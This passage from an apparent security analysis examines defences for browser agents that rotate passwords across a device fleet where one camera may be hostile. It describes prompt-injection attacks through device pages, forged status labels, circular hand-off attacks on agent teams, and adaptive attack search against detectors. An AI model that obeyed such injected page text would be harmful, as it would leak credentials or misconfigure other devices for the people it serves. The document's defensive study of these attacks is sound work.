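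*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys how trusted execution environments (TEEs) could protect agents. It identifies a malicious cloud operator as the main attacker TEEs are designed to stop. If the password-changing agent runs on a rented server, a TEE could keep the server's owner from reading passwords in the agent's memory or changing its code unnoticed. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running API routers in TEEs as well.

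A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects only what is inside it. An agent in a protected server may still send its prompts to a model on an unprotected graphics processor. TEEs can also leak information through timing and other side channels, and a cloud provider can switch them off.

A TEE doesn't stop prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to break into it. The agent requests the camera's page, the TEE accepts the page as normal input, and the model processes the attacker's text. If that text leads the model to open the router's settings, the expected code carries out the action. Attestation still succeeds because the code hasn't changed. Forough and colleagues make the same point about model poisoning. A model poisoned before it entered the TEE would pass attestation and then behave as the attacker intended.

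Encryption and isolation also no longer protect the password once the agent has sent it to the camera. The TEE can protect the other 199 passwords from the host's owner, but not from a misled agent that is authorized to use them.

### Device identity and remote attestation

When a browser connects to the camera over HTTPS, the camera proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. If the certificate matches the one in the operator's inventory, the agent has probably reached the right camera, or at least someone with its key. The match doesn't show whether the camera's firmware is compromised, because compromised firmware can use the same key.

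An attacker who copies the camera's key can impersonate the camera from another machine, even after the camera is replaced, until the operator removes its certificate from the inventory. If the certificate is self-signed, the operator may also have recorded it after the compromise. In that case, a later match shows only that the same key is still in use.

Remote attestation could provide evidence about the device's software. It starts with a small piece of code that the attacker can't change, usually in the processor. Each stage of the start-up process measures the next stage before running it and adds the result to a running hash:

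m₀ = 0 and mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, H(cᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the i-th piece of software. A verifier outside the device sends a random number r, and protected hardware returns a signature over mₙ and r. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that r is the number it just sent, and compares mₙ with the manufacturer's value for that firmware version. Changing any measured piece of software changes mₙ, and r prevents the device from reusing an old answer.

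The verifier must also link this answer to the particular camera and connection. Otherwise a compromised camera could forward the request to an uncompromised camera of the same model and return that camera's answer.

Attestation would be stronger than the integrity checker on the Ivanti appliances, where malware could rewrite the list of approved checksums, because it keeps the signing key in protected hardware and the approved values outside the device.

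A measurement taken at start-up would still miss later changes, such as the one intruders made in memory on Cisco firewalls. It would probably also miss the altered NetScaler login page. Genuine firmware can also display a hostile hostname, run a script hidden in the hostname, or store settings that an attacker chose. Forough and colleagues warn more generally that verifying a component's identity doesn't make its reports true.

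Many devices can't provide attestation because it has to be part of the design. The device needs a protected key and unchangeable code to make the first measurement. The manufacturer has to publish the correct measurement for every firmware version, and the operator needs software to check it. Some device processors include suitable features, such as Arm's TrustZone, but these don't help if the manufacturer never connected them to the start-up process. Adding attestation in an ordinary firmware update wouldn't help on older hardware, since compromised firmware could report the expected measurement.

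A mixed fleet will probably contain some devices that pass attestation, some that fail, and some that don't support it. A failure may mean that the device is compromised, or only that the manufacturer hasn't published a reference value for the latest update. If the agent skips every device without a valid result, most of the older equipment may keep its old passwords.

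## Defences and what survives a fully hostile device

A defence survives a fully hostile device if it still works when every label, form, status message and log entry on the device's pages is false. Defences that limit what the agent can reach mostly survive, while those that judge the page's content mostly do not. However, limiting the agent's reach protects the other 199 devices and does little for the compromised one.

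### Detectors and hardened prompts

A detector inspects a page before the agent acts on it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) combines two detectors with a guard made of ordinary code. A filter in the browser looks for text that a person couldn't see because it is nearly transparent, tiny or off the screen. A language model in the cloud looks for manipulation, such as fake system messages or false urgency. The guard checks each request the agent wants to send. It blocks requests to sites that aren't on an allowlist and, if the user only asked for information, requests that would change or delete something.

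The test set had 1,000 samples, of which 322 were harmless tasks and the rest attacks.

| Layers switched on | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Edge filter | 86.9% |
| Edge filter and cloud model | 39.2% |
| Edge filter, cloud model and guard | 0.88% |

The 100% appears to come from assuming that every attack succeeds unless a layer blocks it. Lan and Kaul describe the 86.9% as the share of semantic attacks (those that work by persuasion) that the edge filter missed, but from their own counts it seems to be the share of all attacks. The filter stopped 89 of about 678, so it also missed well over half of the 240 hidden-text attacks it was built to catch.

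The guard cut the rate from 39.2% to under 1% without judging the page. If the list of allowed addresses for the camera's session contained only the camera, the guard would still block a request to the router. But rotating the camera's password means sending a change request to an allowed address, so the guard has to let that through. Lan and Kaul found that two of 100 attacks written in polite business language worked by getting the system to class the task as one that may make changes, and a password rotation is already in that class. The guard also works by intercepting two browser functions that scripts use to send requests. Many old device pages submit plain HTML forms, which use neither, so an operator would need to put the same check in a proxy.

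The under-1% figure also depends on who wrote the attacks. Lan and Kaul tried three strategies designed to get around their defence, and two of 300 attempts succeeded, but they don't describe the attacker revising failed attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much revision matters by testing 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attackers wrote candidate attacks, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

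Two of the 12 defences harden the prompt against injection. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that Nasr and colleagues refined by search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a prerequisite for the user's request, which repeating the request does not counter.

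The camera's attacker gets perhaps one attempt a quarter on the real agent, but can buy the same camera, pay for access to the same model, and revise the attack at home. An operator comparing detectors should therefore ask for results against an attacker who adapts to the detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in browser agents, includes a tool that revises attacks using feedback from the target agent. It also warns that converting a page between formats can remove or alter an injection, which makes it hard to compare detectors that read different formats.

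Better detectors for injected instructions would still miss a forged status line, because it contains no instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, lists such malicious data separately from injected instructions.

### Information-flow control with labels

In information-flow control, code labels each piece of data, and the label determines what the data may influence and where it may go. This defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack. *SPIDES* applies it to a browser agent in five steps.

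1. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust. Those operators label the parts of their pages as trusted or untrusted, and state which sites may read any confidential parts.
2. Before the model sees a page, the software replaces untrusted and confidential text with placeholders.
3. The model can ask to see the text behind a placeholder. If that text is untrusted, the software treats everything the model does afterwards as influenced by it.
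4. Before each action, code checks the labels. On a trusted site, the agent may click or submit only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. On any other site, the agent may also act if that site is an authorised reader of all the data involved.
5. If an action breaks these rules, the software asks the user to approve it.

The extra condition for sites outside the list is

d ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx

where d is the destination, R_arg is the set of authorised readers of the data in the action, and R_ctx is the set of authorised readers of everything the model has seen so far.

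The researchers tested this on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, giving the attacker full control of the model's output whenever untrusted text reached it. No attack succeeded with any of the five models, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against a defence that only restores the separation between origins. The agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. The absence of successful attacks is stronger evidence than a detector's near-zero attack success rate because it doesn't depend on how the model responds, although it does depend on the labels.

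If the operator puts the compromised camera on the trusted list, every forged heading reaches the model without a placeholder. This happens because an ordinary camera's pages have no labels, and the software treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted. A hostile hostname on an uncompromised router also reaches the model without one. The paper acknowledges that trusting the wrong operator removes the protection.

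Leaving the camera off the trusted list works better, at least in theory. The model receives placeholders, requests the text behind them, and becomes "influenced" for the rest of the session. It can still send the camera's password to the camera, which is an authorised reader of it, but needs approval to send the router's password there. If the router is on the trusted list, the agent also needs approval to click anything on the router.

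The operator doesn't know which device is compromised, so the list would have to change every session to exclude the current device and include the other 199. If all 200 were left off, an agent misled by the camera could log in to the router and change its settings without breaking a rule, because the router is an authorised reader of its own password. *SPIDES* assumes that users have accounts only on trusted sites, and its tests reflect that, so this use of the rules is untested.

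The arrangement interferes little with a password rotation, because nothing the agent reads on one device needs to guide what it does on another. For a task like "give the new cameras the same settings as the old ones", it would require a person's approval at every step that matters. Even in the published tests, the agents already needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, which would come to about 370 for the fleet. The simulated user in those tests never approved an unsafe request.

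### What remains when the interface is untrusted

*Secure-CUA* shows more clearly how much an agent depends on the labels around it. The system divides each observation into a trusted part, v_t, and an untrusted part, u_t. Using only v_t, the model writes a short program for the next action. The program fixes which questions to ask about u_t and what the answers may be used for. In symbols,

a_t = f(v_t, g(u_t))

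where g extracts the answers, f turns them into an action, and the program has fixed both before anything reads u_t.

In the paper's example, a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's "Description" field. The program specifies typing as the operation and "Description" as the target, and the review can supply only the text to type. A separate model finds the field on a copy of the page with the review masked, and then code inserts the review. If the review contains an instruction to use the "Title" field, the model that finds the field doesn't see it.

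Masking the page during this search matters because an agent can have a sound plan and still click the wrong button. The researchers attacked an earlier system, CaMeL-CUA, which fixes its whole plan in advance but searches for buttons on the unmasked page. In four of five runs, misleading content left the plan unchanged but made the system downvote one forum post when the task was to upvote another.

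The new system completed 53.55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA. These averages come from 6,000 runs covering 400 tasks with three models. The system took about three times as long as the unprotected agent, and at that ratio the quarterly rotation would take about 26 hours instead of eight and a half. The runs contained no attacks. The security claim is based on a proof that assumes the application's own labels and controls are trustworthy and third-party content, such as reviews and advertisements, is not.

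On the compromised camera, the attacker writes the application's own labels and controls. If the operator marks all of them as untrusted, v_t is empty. The program has to name its target in advance, but the model that looks for the target sees only masks and has almost nothing to find, so the agent cannot act. If the operator marks the labels as trusted so that the agent can work, the attacker supplies the information used to write the program, and the agent is unprotected.

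One defence is to get v_t from a source other than the suspect camera. An operator could record the address of the password page on an uncompromised camera of the same model, the fields it submits and what each field does. The software could then send the password change without using the suspect camera's labels. This fits the argument in *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) for specialised tools with limits set in code over general browsing agents that judge safety for themselves. Vardanyan runs a company that makes a browser agent.

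A task survives a fully hostile device only if the operator can specify it before opening the page, as with changing a password or switching off a named service. Diagnosis doesn't survive, because the agent would have to rely on what the device reports about itself. Each model and firmware version also needs its own record, which brings back much of the scripting work that browser agents were supposed to remove. An agent could draft each record on a clean unit, so the work would grow with the number of models in the fleet rather than the number of devices.

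### Separating devices and separating roles

A simpler measure is to give every device its own session. The agent starts each session with an empty context and a new browser profile. Its vault token opens only one entry, it can reach only one device over the network, and it can't write to memory that later sessions read. None of these limits depends on what the page shows, so even an attacker who takes complete control of the agent through the camera's page can't use it to reach another device.

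Mosciatti's design divides the work differently, with separate agents for login, change and validation. It is less clear whether this helps. *From Monoliths to Swarms* compared single agents with teams, keeping the task, model, tools and browser the same. Its attacks included a link to a fake Amazon login page and a forum post that recommended fixing a checkout error by uploading the user's session tokens to the attacker's site.

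| Attack and model | Success against one agent | Success against a team |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page, GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |
| Fake login page, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% |
| Session tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Session tokens, GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

Giving only the team's credential manager access to the saved passwords did not protect the Amazon login. When the shopping agent asked for it, the credential manager relied on another agent's summary and supplied the password without checking the page's address. The one large result in favour of teams, from the session-token attack, is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers found in the logs that 22 of the 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, a mistake that would also make ordinary tasks fail.

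Teams of agents are also open to an attack that can't work on a single agent. Text on a hostile page instructed the visiting agent to state its role and involve another agent. The page shown to the second agent contained instructions to hand the task back to the first, and the circular hand-off crashed the run. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rotating agents in a fixed order of login, change and validation should avoid the problem, as long as no agent can hand work backwards.

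In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested 13 arrangements of agents, mainly with GPT-4o. On 100 harmful browser tasks, a single agent completed 10%. A planner with one executor completed 5%, but a planner with two to four specialists completed 27% to 38%. The specialists mostly received single steps such as "click this" or "fill in that", which look harmless without the rest of the task. The teams with specialists were also slightly better at ordinary tasks, so someone comparing only usefulness would have chosen them. With GPT-5.4, no arrangement completed more than 3% of the harmful tasks.

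The attacker in these tests was the user, so the percentages don't apply to attacks from a hostile page, but the loss of context probably does. An agent told only to "submit the recovery password on this form" is less likely to notice that the overall task never required one.

A separate validation agent adds protection only if it gets its evidence from somewhere other than the camera's pages.

### Allowlists and fixed limits on requests

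The operator can enforce a network allowlist on a firewall between the agent and the devices. During the camera's session, the firewall lets the agent's computer reach only the camera and the services the agent depends on. A false page can't change that rule. If an injection causes the agent to try to open the router's settings, the connection fails.

An allowlist does less to protect secrets. Blocking unknown addresses stops an agent on an ordinary website from sending data to the attacker, but an agent administering a compromised camera must be able to send data to a machine the attacker already controls. Anything typed into the camera's pages can then leave through the camera's own internet connection, unless the operator restricts that too. This restriction is often practical because many cameras need to contact only a recorder and an update server, and it limits the attacker even when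 no agent is running.

Limits on fields and values further restrict what the agent can send to the addresses that the firewall allows. For a password rotation, a proxy could permit a login and one password change with the expected fields, and block everything else. The permitted values have to come from the operator or the vault.

On router 12, such limits would stop a wrong request, but they couldn't control what compromised firmware did with a correct one. Static lists can also miss harmful combinations. The six attacks that got through every layer of Lan and Kaul's system combined actions that the rules permitted individually.

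### An approval card built from the real request

*The Verifiable Action Card* gives the human approver a description of the action that code builds from the pending request, in place of the page's own description. Before the agent submits a form, the code reads the form's destination and field values, including those in hidden fields. It displays them in the browser's own interface, which the page can't alter, with "Deny" as the default. When the request leaves, the code checks the important values again and stops the request if they have changed.

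In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" submitted a transfer of 5,000 to a stranger. A conventional confirmation asked the user to approve "Save draft", while the card showed the transfer, the recipient and the amount. Across all the attack scenarios, 78% of attacks succeeded with no confirmation, 72% with the conventional one and none with the card. A program stood in for the user and denied every action the card marked as high risk, so the results show that the card displayed the right information, but not how often a tired administrator would act on it. The agents needed 0.94 confirmations per legitimate task, or nearly 190 for the fleet.

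For an agent administering devices, the card would reveal that a button labelled "Next" submits a factory reset, or that a form contains an extra DNS setting, once someone had extended the card's list of important values from payments to device settings. It would also reveal that the router's password was about to go to the camera's address.

If the card displays "remote access: off, router 12", the browser really is about to send that, but the device still determines the effect.

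### Independent verification

To learn the effect, the operator needs evidence that the device doesn't produce.

A network scan from a separate machine can test whether the device accepts connections it should refuse. To test remote access, the scanning machine has to connect from outside the network. A successful connection proves that the change meant to block it failed, but a refused connection is weaker evidence of success, since compromised firmware can accept connections only from the attacker's address or only at certain times.

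**Traffic observation.** A switch can copy the camera's traffic to a monitoring machine, or an upstream firewall can record which addresses the camera contacts. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its destination. A camera that regularly sends data to an unknown server warrants investigation, whatever its status page shows. Monitoring works only if the switch or firewall is uncompromised, and it can miss malware that sends nothing for months.

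**Configuration backups.** The device produces the backups it exports, so compromised firmware can forge them. A backup can still expose an attacker who has altered only the web pages, because other software may still write the file correctly. An older backup, or a configuration stored on a central controller, is useful for showing what the settings should be.

**Physical checks.** A person can measure the motor's speed, look at the valve, or unplug the camera and see whether the suspicious traffic stops. A technician can sometimes read the firmware directly from the memory chip, without relying on the running device, and compare it with the manufacturer's copy. Reading the chip takes skill and time, so it suits a few important devices but not a quarterly check of 200.

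Most of these checks can miss a compromise, so a clean result should lower suspicion without ending it. Let p be the probability that a device is compromised before the check, and d the probability that the check would detect a compromise. If the check never raises false alarms, the probability of compromise after a clean result is

P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For a device chosen at random from a fleet with one compromised camera, the probability of compromise, p, is 0.5%. A clean result from a check that detects 60% of compromises reduces this to about 0.2%. If the operator already had reason to put p at 50%, the same result reduces it to about 29%.

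### When to reinstall the firmware first

Rotating a device's password sends the new password to that device. If the operator has specific evidence that a device is compromised, such as unexplained traffic or a setting that contradicts an outside test, the agent should skip it until someone has reinstalled its firmware. The same applies to a device that was exposed if the manufacturer reports that attackers are exploiting that model.

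For weaker evidence, the choice depends on cost. Reinstalling is worthwhile if

P × L > C

where L is the expected loss from continuing to use a compromised device and C is the cost of reinstalling. If C is USD 100 of staff time and L is USD 5,000, the threshold is 2%. The device with a remaining probability of 29% is well above it, and the randomly chosen one is well below. For a controller that runs a production line, C includes the downtime, so the operator may isolate the device and wait for planned maintenance. L is usually larger there too.

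The order of work matters.

1. Disconnect the device from the rest of the network, and don't log in to it. If the organisation wants to investigate, someone should collect the evidence before a restart, because some malware exists only in memory.
2. On an uncompromised computer, download the firmware from the manufacturer and check its signature.
3. Install it through a recovery mode that doesn't rely on the running firmware. The device's own upgrade page can fake the process, as PHASEJAM did, and SPAWNANT survived a real upgrade.
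4. Re-enter the settings from the operator's records. Restoring the device's last backup could restore an account that the attacker added.
5. Close the hole the attacker used, create a new certificate key, and only then set a new password.
6. Reconnect the device and test it from outside.

If the device has no independent recovery mode, or malware may have reached the code that starts the firmware, replacing the device is safer.

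The agent shouldn't have to wait to work on the remaining devices, and it should start by changing any passwords they shared with the suspect camera. But if the router is suspect, the operator should deal with it before the agent sends new passwords through it.

### Defences against the four harms

The table assumes that everything the current device displays is false.

| Defence | Credential theft | Misdirected configuration | Process disruption | Agent subversion |
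|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection detectors and hardened prompts | May stop blunt requests for other passwords | No help against false labels | No help against false errors or results | Fewer successes, but weak against an attacker who adapts |
| Information-flow labels, with the current device untrusted | Keep other devices' passwords off its pages | Stop its pages from guiding changes elsewhere without approval | Little help | Limit a subverted agent to the current device, unless a person approves more |
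| Separate agents for login, change and validation | Help only if code controls what passes between them | No help if all of them read the same pages | Can add hand-off loops | Mixed results, depending on model and design |
| One device per session | Exposes only this device's passwords | Confines wrong changes to this device | Confines a stall, if the session has a time limit | Confines it to this device |
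| Credential tool tied to one device | Protects other devices' passwords | No help | No help | Limits what a subverted agent can steal |
| Network allowlist | Blocks other destinations, but not the device itself | Blocks changes to other devices | Blocks restarts of other devices | Confines it to allowed addresses |
| Fixed fields and values | Can block unexpected secrets in a form | Block wrong requests, but can't control what hostile firmware does | Block unrequested restarts, with the same limit | Restrict it to permitted requests |
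| Approval card built from the real request | Shows where a password is going | Shows the request, but not its effect | Shows a restart or reset before it is sent | Lets a person stop unrequested actions |
| Independent verification | May reveal later use of a stolen password | Can reveal a wrong setting by its effects | Can reveal a false success or an unsafe process | Can reveal changes on other devices |
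| Reinstalling the firmware first | Sends the new password to clean firmware | Restores accurate pages | Removes false results, at the cost of downtime | Removes the attacker's pages until another compromise |
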